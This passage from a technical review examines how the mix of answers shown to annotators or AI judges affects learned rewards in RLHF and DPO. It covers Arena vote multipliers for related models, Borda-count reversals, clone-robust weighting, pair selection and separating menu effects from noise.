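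$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1-P(i \succ j)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j).$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores, and $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. A $k$ above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the score gap implies. At $k = 1.37$, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The researchers labeled each pair's relationship before looking at any votes, dropped ties, and kept pairs with at least 50 remaining votes. The table gives their estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

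| Relationship | Example | $k$, 2023–24 votes | $k$, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | Two dated releases of GPT-4 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
| Sizes in one generation | Llama 3 70B and 8B | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Other models from one lab | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

The 2025 votes come from the Arena release of about 140,000 conversations and cover 53 newer models. There are only a thirteenth as many votes as in the earlier data, too few to establish each multiplier separately. But all three multipliers are above 1, and with a looser cutoff of 30 votes per pair, they jointly differ from the Bradley–Terry prediction (p = 0.004). The result is consistent with the earlier one but too imprecise to show that the effect is the same size.

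#### Shared luck

An older model of choice, from Louis Thurstone, gives $k$ a simple interpretation. Suppose that an answer's appeal on a particular vote is its model's score plus some random luck, such as whether the prompt suits the model. The luck has variance $\sigma^2$, and its correlation between the two models is $\rho$. The difference between their luck then has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and

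$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both models tend to be lucky and unlucky on the same votes, most of the luck cancels out, and a small gap in score decides more votes. Comparing a related pair with unrelated pairs, whose correlation is $\rho_0$, gives

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}.$$

If luck is uncorrelated between unrelated models, a $k$ of 1.37 means that $1 - \rho = 1/1.37^2 = 0.53$, so the correlation between two versions of a model is 0.47. It is 0.37 between two sizes of a model and 0.20 between other models from one lab. Bakshi and colleagues treat these as lower bounds, because even unrelated models train on similar data. If the correlation between unrelated models, $\rho_0$, is 0.3, the three correlations become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44. All these figures are approximate, because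 the formula assumes normal noise and the multipliers come from a logistic model.

#### Ties, timing and wording

Two checks suggest that the effect does not come from changes in voters or competitors around a model's launch, when Arena often shows the new model, and often against its predecessor. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a $k$ of 0.99, and leaving out every model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64.

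How ties are handled matters more. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 43% of votes between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when near-copies don't tie, the better one wins more consistently. For versions, the multiplier falls from 1.37 to 1.21 in a statistical model that includes every tie, and to 1.19 if a tie counts as half a win. For sizes, it stays at 1.23 in the model with ties but drops to 1.10 if they count as half wins. Many developers discard ties before training, which leaves them with the votes in which the effect is stronger.

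Bakshi and colleagues also measured how similar the models' answers were. In the 2025 data, $k$ rose by a factor of 1.12 for each standard deviation of similarity in wording. Once the statistical model included this similarity, knowing which language models were related added almost nothing. In a 2024 sample, similarity of formatting, particularly in the use of lists, was the best predictor, and family relationships still added information. In both years, similarity of wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning.

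This fits the idea that voters focus on what differs when two answers look alike, but it doesn't prove it. Related models share much more than wording, and pairs of models that receive many coding prompts will write similar answers for that reason alone.

The effect hardly changes the leaderboard, since about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. It matters more to a lab checking whether its new version beats the old one. On held-out votes, ordinary scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even, and a correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error. Simulations from the fitted model suggest that about 260 direct votes with a winner would be enough to estimate the win rate between two versions or sizes to within three percentage points. If the new model's votes are all against unrelated models, the estimate remains about 2.5 points off no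 matter how many votes the lab collects.

### Different judgments or different prompts?

Shared luck could arise because voters judge an answer differently when the competing answer looks similar, which would be a comparison-set effect. It could also arise because the two models are good and bad at the same tasks, even if every vote follows the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose half of the prompts ask for code and half ask for poems. Model A beats an unrelated model B at odds of 4 to 1 on code and loses at odds of 1 to 4 on poems, so each wins 50% overall. A new version, A+, is 1.5 times as strong as A on both kinds of prompt, so it beats A 60% of the time. Against B, A+ wins 86% of the time on code and 27% on poems, or 56.5% overall. Because A and B are tied overall, we would expect from the overall results that A+ beats A 56.5% of the time, not 60%. That difference corresponds to a $k$ of 1.55,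 even though nobody's judgment depended on how similar the answers were.

A leaderboard gives each model one score for all prompts, so both explanations cause the same error. A reward model $r(x,y)$ scores an answer $y$ to a particular prompt $x$, so it can learn that A's code is better than B's and A's poems are worse, which removes the problem in the example. Only an effect that remains when the prompt is held fixed would carry over to a reward model.

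Differences between annotators are harder to remove. If half of the annotators like jokes and half don't, the same arithmetic applies to a single prompt, and a reward model that gives each answer one score for everyone can't separate the two groups.

Bakshi and colleagues tried to test the prompt explanation by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers didn't shrink, and in the 2025 data they rose to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for other models from one lab. But a topic contains many different prompts, and each Arena prompt receives only one vote, so the data can't show what happens within a prompt.

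### Human ratings and summaries

PRISM has larger menus than Arena. Bakshi and colleagues found that ratings of related models' answers on the same screen tended to be high or low together. After adjusting for each model's average, the correlation was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for sizes of the same model and 0.33 for other models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. By the formula above, the three correlations for related models correspond to multipliers of 1.31, 1.08 and 1.13, which are not far from the Arena results.

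There is weaker evidence that a near-copy of an answer takes votes from the original. The researchers treated the top-rated answer as the participant's choice and compared sets of answers with and without a second version of the same model. When the second version was present, the log-odds of an unrelated answer beating the first version's answer rose by 0.17, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.39. The shift was close to zero when the added model was a different size of the same model or another model from the same lab. It was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1 (0.40, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.69), which sometimes gave identical answers. These comparisons also combine different prompts and participants, so even the Claude result could arise without any change in judgment.

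In MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, researchers assigned pairs of models by design, so Arena's way of choosing opponents can't affect the result. The multiplier was 1.47 for one pair of sizes, but the interval ran from 0.83 to 2.37. The dataset has only six models, too few to settle the question.

In the test closest to a reward model, Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 177,467 comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The summaries came from a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained an early reward model on human comparisons. Bakshi and colleagues gave each summary its own quality score for its post, much as a reward model would. Two summaries from the same model are about as close to near-copies as answers get, and chatbot training often uses such pairs. For these pairs, $k$ was 1.17, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.24.

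If that were right, a standard reward model would exaggerate the differences between answers from the same chatbot. A 60% win rate gives a fitted gap of 0.41, but the gap should be 0.35 on the scale of the reference pairs, which paired a human summary with a model's.

Several findings cast doubt on the result. In the training data, $k$ was 1.02, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.08. In the validation data it was 1.08, with an interval that also included 1. Among all pairs of model-written summaries, decisiveness fell as the summaries became more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern. A more precise calculation left the same-model figure at 1.16 but raised the figure for models from different families from 1.04 to 1.15. When the researchers simulated data with a known multiplier, their estimate was sometimes off by about half the size of the supposed effect. They call the test inconclusive.

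### AI judges and a third answer

Researchers can give an AI judge the same prompt as many times as they like, so they can test Luce's axiom directly. Bakshi and colleagues had eight models answer 200 Arena prompts, then asked four inexpensive judges (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5) to pick the best of two or three answers. They collected 138,400 judgments.

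In the main comparison, each menu held an answer from one model, an answer from an outsider, and a third answer from either the first model's sibling or an unrelated model of similar strength. If a near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles, the outsider should do better against the first model when the sibling is present. The sibling and the unrelated model had to be similar in strength because a judge that sometimes picks a position regardless of content pulls every answer's share towards one-third. If the two models differed in quality, that pull could look like a similarity effect.

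When results were pooled over prompts, the sibling added 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16) to the log-odds of the outsider beating the first model. With a shift of that size, the outsider would win about 52.5% of the time in what was an even contest. The average shift was positive for all four judges.

The researchers then compared the odds within each prompt before combining the results. The shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each still showed a clear shift of 0.12. The estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 were slightly negative, and their intervals included zero.

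The code-and-poems example shows how pooling can inflate the figure. Adding A+ to a menu of A and B moves the pooled odds of B over A from even to 1.36 to 1, although the odds between A and B don't change on either kind of prompt. Siblings in the experiment did tend to succeed on the same prompts. The correlation between their win rates was 0.35 for versions and 0.27 for sizes, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models, so pooling probably explains part of the original 0.10. For a reward model trained on AI judgments, the relevant figure is the within-prompt 0.03, which is consistent with a small effect but doesn't establish one across judges.

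#### Other tests of AI choosers

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a larger and more tightly controlled test on a different task. They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and gives each label a probability. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. For each text, they started with the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label.

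Adding a label similar to the wrong one took probability from the wrong one and moved the log-odds towards the right answer by 0.099 (interval 0.073 to 0.124), which is the similarity effect. The result rules out attraction for these labels, since attraction would have moved the odds the other way. The experiment didn't test a decoy of the kind Huber used, because the added labels were similar to the wrong one but not worse versions of it.

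Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label produced a result between the predictions of the two main theories. The right label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts a fall to about 49% and Tversky's theory predicts almost no fall. Tversky's theory also predicts that the two wrong labels will split their combined probability equally, but the paraphrase got only about a third of it.

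Jev's probabilities also moved for reasons largely unrelated to similarity. Adding an unrelated news topic shifted the log-odds between the other two labels by 0.20 to 0.23 (root mean square), compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for ordinary variation between runs, even though the added topic received at most 0.1% of the probability. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label nearly eliminated the dependence on the list, but picking the label with the strongest "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate. A second model, which scores every label independently, was almost unaffected by added labels. An ordinary reward model also scores each answer independently, so any menu effect in its scores must come from the judgments it was trained on.

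Tripathi and colleagues ran a simpler test with chatbot answers. They asked two Llama 3 judges to rank answers A, B and C, then replaced C with another answer, D. The swap reversed the order of A and B in 7.1% of cases for the larger judge and 10.5% for the smaller one. When C or D was listed first, the rates rose to 13.5% and 17.0%. The researchers didn't record whether C and D resembled A or B, so the results can't distinguish similarity from attraction. They also didn't test a harmless change, such as rewording the instructions, which might reverse some close rankings too.

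The clearest attraction effect in language models was found in older models choosing between options described by a few simple attributes, which is also where the effect is clearest in people. Valkanova and Yordanov had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six jobs. In one example, the first nurse had three years' experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, while the second had six and three. The decoy had two and five, which is worse than the first nurse on both counts. Adding a decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate who dominated it. The exception was GPT-4 hiring a mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared only once the decoy had the same degree as the favored candidate. A warning about decoys didn't remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

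None of these experiments deliberately adds a slightly worse copy of a chatbot answer. The closest case is the three-answer test by Bakshi and colleagues, which includes pairs of larger and smaller models. The smaller model's answer may often be a weaker version of the larger one's. With prompts pooled, three of the judges showed a similarity effect for these pairs. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge, votes shifted from the outsider to the larger model instead, which is consistent with an attraction effect.

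## Can the mix of answers change the learned reward when nobody's judgment changes?

Adding a third answer can reverse the order of two others' fitted scores, even if every annotator sees only two answers at a time and never changes their verdict on a pair. Disagreement among the annotators is enough to make this possible. The reversal then comes from which pairs the developer included.

### A reversal with perfectly consistent annotators

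Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers to a prompt A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Annotators always choose according to their own ranking, whatever else is on the screen. If the developer compares only A with B, A wins 55% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ higher than B's.

Now the developer adds C and collects the same number of judgments for each pair. A still beats B 55% of the time and beats C 55% of the time. B beats C every time, because both groups prefer B to C.

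| Answer | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | +0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

B's fitted score is now 0.53 higher than A's, which implies that B beats A 63% of the time. In the data, B wins only 45% of their comparisons. Collecting a million more judgments in the same proportions would not remove this discrepancy.

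No set of three scores fits all the results. A's record puts it 0.20 above both B and C, which would make B and C equal, yet B always beats C. The fit has to compromise, and it does so by matching totals. At the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For A,

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10.$$

The model predicts too few wins for A over B and too many for A over C, and the two errors cancel. B's perfect record against C can therefore outweigh its losses to A.

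Whether A or B leads depends on how often each pair appears. If A–B comparisons make up about 69% of the data and the other two pairs share the rest equally, A and B tie. If A–B comparisons make up a smaller share, B leads. The result also depends on how people rank the third answer. If everyone had ranked it last, A would have stayed ahead, with 1.55 wins to B's 1.45.

A developer looking for a compromise might prefer B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. But B's victory depends on C being in the data, and C may be there only because a chatbot happened to write it.

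### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The example is a case of a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context: anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that Bradley–Terry learning then ranks answers by their Borda count,

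$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judgments that prefer $a$ to $b$. The reason is the matching of totals. An answer with score $r$ has a predicted total of $\sum_c \sigma(r - r_c)$, which rises with $r$, so an answer with more wins must get a higher score.

The theorem assumes that the set of answers is finite, the data are unlimited, and the developer draws pairs uniformly at random. The fit can give each answer any score, with a small penalty on large scores because otherwise the score of an answer that always wins would grow without limit. The theorem also assumes that each pair has one fixed win probability, whatever else the annotator has seen. This rules out comparison-set effects in the strict sense, but the ranking still depends on the set of answers.

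Real reward models meet few of these conditions. Most pairs get one or a few judgments, developers rarely draw pairs uniformly, and a neural network applies what it learns about one answer to similar ones. When some pairs appear more often than others, the fit still balances predicted and actual wins, but only over the comparisons that took place. The learned order may then differ from the Borda count, as it does in the example when A–B comparisons dominate. The theorem is a better guide to what the method aims at than to what a particular model will learn.

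Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals an answer's percentile in each annotator's own ranking, averaged over annotators. Adding C widens the distance between B and A in the rankings of the 45% who place C between them, and leaves it unchanged for the 55% who place C below both. The number of answers between two others thus acts as a measure of how strongly people prefer one to the other, although nobody reported strength of preference. In decision by sampling, a person values an option in much the same way, by its rank among other options.

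A developer might instead want the reward to reflect the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority would benefit greatly from it. The average benefit favors mentioning the grant, but the Borda count favors leaving it out. The two rankings agree if people's disagreements act like the same kind of random noise for every answer. In general, no method is guaranteed to recover the average from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

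In a simulation, the answers were numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an answer below 0.8 at its own number. For answers at 0.8 or above, half of the people valued the answer at twice its number and half valued it at zero, so the average value was still the number itself. An answer just below 0.8 had a Borda count of almost 0.9, while the answer at 1, which had the highest average value, had a Borda count of only 0.55. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

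A test with human data also shows a mix changing a reward model, though this mix was of instructions to annotators. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators chose the more helpful answer in one half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other. Researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then had them score a safe and a harmful answer to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. The labels in each half were the same throughout. This result does not specifically test the Borda count, because many ways of averaging would have put the combined model between the other two.

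The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% in the first example pretended to prefer C to B, their favorite, A, would come first with 1.10 wins, ahead of C with 1.00 and B with 0.90.

### Does reward learning assume independence or violate it?

The name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" covers two different properties. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) criticizes reward learning for assuming one of them, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) criticizes it for violating the other. Both criticisms are right, even though they seem to contradict each other.

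Xu and colleagues mean Luce's axiom, which is about the odds of choices from a menu. Fixed scores always satisfy it, but people's choices may not.

The other property, from voting theory, applies to rules for combining many people's rankings. It requires the outcome between A and B to depend only on how each person ranks A against B. The worked example violates it, because adding C reversed the order of A and B although nobody changed their mind about those two. This is consistent with Luce's axiom, which covers changes to the menu while the scores stay fixed, because adding C changed the data from which the developer fits the scores.

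#### Four answers on a screen

Xu and colleagues used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer it briefly and GPT-4 in more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, selecting for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. There were two training sets, each with 800 menus of answers. Each menu in the first set had one answer from each model, and each menu in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

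A reward model trained on the pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. One trained on the menus of four got fewer than half right and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. This happens because, on a menu of four, GPT-4's 70% of the choices is split among three similar answers, about 23% each, while the only GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. A model that obeys Luce's axiom would therefore score GPT-3.5 higher by $\ln(30/23.3) \approx 0.25$. Trained on the pairs, it would correctly score GPT-4 higher by 0.85.

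This is the similarity effect, and its cause is known because the simulated annotators had the same preferences in both conditions and only the number of near-equivalent answers changed. The experiment is small and extreme. It used one prompt and no human annotators, and every large menu had three answers of one kind, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those details.

Xu and colleagues study a mathematical version with two kinds of answer and two groups of people. They prove that, on menus containing both kinds, the more popular kind gets the lower score if it makes up a smaller share of the choices than of the answers shown. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind and the chatbot writes that kind 80% of the time. On mixed menus of four, that kind makes up about 66% of the answers, so being chosen 60% of the time isn't enough to earn it the higher score. On mixed menus of two, each kind makes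 up half the answers, so the majority's favorite scores higher. The error on larger menus is therefore more likely when the chatbot already writes mostly popular answers.

Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into pairs might give more robust results, but warn that this may have other flaws. The usual conversion, which matches the chosen answer against each of the others, doesn't help here. Of ten choices from the menus of four, seven favor a GPT-4 answer, and each yields one win over GPT-3.5. The other three favor the GPT-3.5 answer, and each yields three wins over GPT-4. GPT-3.5 therefore wins nine of the 16 comparisons between the models, and its fitted lead is again 0.25. Full rankings would avoid this problem, because someone who wanted detail would place all three GPT-4 answers above the short one. Anyone who converts the Community Alignment choices into pairs should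 therefore check how similar the answers on each menu are.

#### Adding green

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the voting property with a small language model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The prompt asked for a favorite color, and the training data were 2,048 synthetic choices. In the simulated population, 60% ranked blue first, red second and green third, and 40% ranked red first, green second and blue third. This is the A, B, C example with blue as A, red as B and green as C, but with slightly different shares.

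A model trained only on choices between red and blue answered "blue" almost every time. When green was added to the choices, it answered "red" almost every time, although nobody's ranking of red and blue had changed. In a group of five people, red wins 7 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. With this pattern of rankings, the majority's favorite needs more than two-thirds support to stay ahead once the third option is in the data. The reversal carried through from the reward model to the trained chatbot, though the experiment used one-word answers and drew choices uniformly from all pairs.

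The paper proposes replacing the reward score with a maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average in majority votes. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it gets all the probability. A model trained to approximate this lottery answered "blue" whether or not the data included green. When the simulated preferences ran in a circle, so that each color beat one rival and lost to the other, the model gave each color about a third of the time, while the standard method arbitrarily settled on one.

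The lottery removes the dependence on green by no longer requiring each answer to have one score, so it replaces the reward model. When one answer beats every other, the size of its majorities also doesn't matter. An answer that 51% of people prefer to every alternative would get all the probability, even if the other 49% detested it.

### Near-copies in the data

Chatbots often produce several versions of the same answer, so duplicates are a likely cause of an uneven mix. Under the Borda count, a duplicate helps whichever answers tend to beat it. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* examines whether voters judge similar answers more decisively, but duplicates can shift the scores even if voters don't.

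Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, demonstrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and also simulated three types of annotator. Of the annotators, 40% preferred romance, then art, then food; 30% preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30% preferred art, then food, then romance. The two datasets had 1,000 comparisons each. The first used only these descriptions, and the second added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to the ones about food.

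The rankings alone predict what should happen:

| Topic | Win total with three topics | With restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Art | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Food | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Restaurants | – | 1.4 |

Art beats food 70% of the time and romance beats it only 40%, so adding a second food-like topic helps art more than romance. As predicted, the trained reward models gave romance the highest average score in the first dataset and art the highest in the second, although the annotators' views of art and romance were the same in both.

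The proposed remedy gives similar answers less weight. Each answer is a point in a space of text features, and its weight $w$ is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The training loss then becomes

$$-\sum_{x_1,x_2} w(x_1)\,w(x_2)\,p(x_1 \succ x_2)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big),$$

plus a weighted penalty on large scores. If food and restaurants split the weight that food had alone, they count together as one opponent, and romance returns to the top. In the experiment, the average scores for the three original topics hardly changed when the restaurant descriptions were added to the weighted version.

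Procaccia and colleagues prove that a close enough near-copy can shift the weighted scores only slightly, whereas the standard method has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly and that the data contain enough judgments of every pair to give accurate win rates. Real datasets rarely contain that many judgments, because most chatbot answers appear in only one comparison. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers first and treating each group as one alternative. They also say that their example doesn't show how common the problem is, since ordinary descriptions of Paris would mix the topics more.

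The weights replace a reference set that depends on how often the chatbot produced each kind of answer with one that depends on how the developer measures similarity and where the space of possible answers ends. A strange answer far from all the others would get a large weight, even if nobody would want it. Weighting also doesn't undo the reversal in the A, B, C example if C is a genuinely different answer, because then there is no duplicate to discount.

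### What easy and close pairs teach

The quality of the alternatives can also change the learned reward. When one answer is plainly better, a single judgment is nearly always enough to identify it, but gives little information about the size of the gap. Even 20 wins out of 20 are compatible with a large gap or an enormous one. Each judgment carries statistical information $p(1-p)$ about the gap, where $p$ is the probability that the better answer wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 when the better answer wins 95% of the time, so measuring the gap equally precisely takes about five times as many judgments in the second case.

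Close pairs have the opposite problem, because their results are sensitive to small differences in score but each judgment is little better than a coin toss. If the better answer wins 55% of the time, it takes about 400 judgments to put its win rate two standard errors above one half. Developers don't collect that many for one pair, so the reward model has to learn from what many close pairs have in common.

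Easy pairs also lose most of their effect early in training. Once the model gives the right answer a 95% chance of winning, each such pair pushes the scores apart only a tenth as strongly as when the model scored the two answers equally. A dataset of easy pairs can therefore produce a model that recognizes bad answers reliably but has learned little about choosing between good ones.

The balance between easy pairs (a good answer and a poor one) and close pairs (two good answers) can also change what the model rewards. For example, a very crude reward model might look only at which answer is longer. In easy pairs, the longer answer wins 80% of the time, because many poor answers break off early. In close pairs, length makes no difference. The model therefore gives the longer answer a bonus of 1.39 when trained on easy pairs, 0.62 when trained on an even mix, and none when trained on close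 pairs. A large reward model could learn that length matters only when an answer is incomplete, but it would need both kinds of pair to learn this.

### Chosen and rejected answers in direct preference optimization

Experiments on pair selection mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward with

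$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which measures how much more likely the chatbot $\pi$ has become to give answer $y$ than its starting version $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the chatbot can drift from that version.

Three studies from 2025 varied which pairs of answers were used to train reward models. AI models scored each answer on its own, and the researchers then formed pairs from those scores, so the pairing could not affect the scores. The studies therefore show how much selection alone can change the result of training, but they provide no evidence of comparison-set effects in people.

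Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five answers to each prompt. They measured the trained chatbot's length-corrected win rate against a reference model on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares the two models' answers. On the larger of their two datasets, when the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen answer was always the best, changing the rejected one from second-best to worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

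A second experiment separated the quality of the answers from the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. Better answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were identical. The rejected answers also had to improve in the first comparison to keep the gap steady, but the earlier results suggest that the chosen answers made most of the difference.

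Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO learns when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold. If chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the implied reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often an answer is chosen to how often it is rejected, so the reward depends directly on the data's composition. In the A, B, C example, B is chosen 1.45 times for every 0.55 times it is rejected, and A is chosen 1.10 times for every 0.90, so this formula also ranks B first.

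A moderate gap between the two answers' scores can work better than a larger one. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score answers from 0 to 9, then trained on sets of 30,000 pairs. The average result on six benchmarks was 1.29 points higher with pairs whose scores differed by two or three than with pairs whose scores differed by one, and 5.42 points higher than with pairs whose scores differed by four or more. With the gaps held similar, the average was 9.35 points higher when the chosen answers scored at least 8 than when they scored 6 or less.

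Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, generated 200 answers per prompt and selected seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. For one version of Llama 3, pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below gave the highest win rate, 48.18%. The common practice of pairing the best answer with the worst scored about three points lower. Pairing answers two and one standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.63%, which fits the idea that models learn little from close pairs when each pair has a single label.

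Training on the best and worst answers produced the lowest training loss but not the best chatbot, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. They advise developers to reject the worst of five random answers and choose the best of as many as their budget allows. This may explain why Pan's team saw no harm from rejecting the worst answer, since the worst of five is usually much less bad than the worst of 200.

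Selection can also teach a model to recognize where an answer came from. He and colleagues got an average score of 29.39 on three benchmarks when they paired the chatbot's own answers with those of other models and either could be the chosen answer. When the chosen answers always came from the chatbot and the rejected ones from other models, the average fell to 23.37. Reversing the sources lowered it to 15.88. They think the model learned superficial signs of the source instead of quality. A reward model could do the same if nearly all the chosen answers came from one source.

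The chosen answer may matter less for reward models than for DPO, which works partly by imitation. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and took the rejected ones from the chatbot as it trained, the win rate was 37.6%, against 35.8% for a chatbot trained only to copy the chosen answers. A reward model doesn't write answers and learns only from the difference between the two in each pair, so it could still learn something useful from a weak chosen answer if the rejected one is worse in an informative way.

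## How can these effects be told from noise, and does training pass them on?

People score the same answer differently even when nothing around it has changed, so two different scores don't prove a comparison-set effect. Distinguishing the effect from noise matters because more labels reduce ordinary noise but can't remove an error that every label shares, as with the translation workers who all followed one order.

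### Errors that more labels can't remove

A rating of answer $i$ in comparison set $c$ can be written as

$$Y = q_i + b_{ic} + e,$$

where $q_i$ is the answer's average rating over all the sets it might appear in, $b_{ic}$ is the shift caused by this particular set, and $e$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If $n$ people rate the answer in the same set, the expected squared error of their average is

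$$b_{ic}^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows, so collecting more ratings doesn't remove the error from the shift. If each person instead gets a randomly drawn set, the shift varies from one rating to the next and averages out like ordinary noise. The expected squared error is then $(\tau^2+\sigma^2)/n$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the shifts.

Suppose people prefer A to B 52% of the time on average over all possible menus, but only 47% of the time on the one menu a developer uses. A majority of 25 annotators will wrongly favor B about 62% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 97% of the time.

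*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. With that many judgments per pair, one careless annotator has little effect on the result, but one answer can still make the other look long-winded to all 25 people.

Counting the people who answer inconsistently doesn't separate the two kinds of error, as harm ratings show. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of those prompts that made the same request in different words. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems,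 a similar share of raters (24%) gave scores that far apart, but the averages differed by about 15 points, at 79.6 and 64.7.

Individual raters were about equally inconsistent in both cases. The gaps canceled out for the app question and mostly pointed the same way for the reactor, so only the reactor ratings contain an error that more raters would fail to remove. (It may not be entirely an error, since one version asks to ignore alarms and the other to suppress automatic shutdown, and a rater could reasonably think one is worse.)

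### An experiment that separates them

Measuring a comparison-set effect requires the same annotator to judge the same answer twice, each time alongside randomly assigned companions (the other answers on the screen). Some annotators see weak companions both times, and others see strong ones both times. The rest switch, half from weak to strong and half from strong to weak, so that a general drift towards stricter or more lenient scoring cancels out. The annotators whose companions don't change provide a baseline for how much people's judgments vary anyway, against which the effect of changing the companions can be measured.

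The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and strong companions lower scores by 5 points. Two ratings of the same answer by the same person then typically differ by about 14 points when the companions stay the same and 15 when they change, and these differences are nearly impossible to tell apart. But if 200 annotators rate the answer in both settings, the average drop of 5 points has a standard error of only 1 point.

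The repeats with unchanged companions are still necessary to measure how inconsistent people's scores usually are. If strong companions raise some people's scores and lower others', the average may not change, and the effect will appear only as inconsistency beyond the usual amount.

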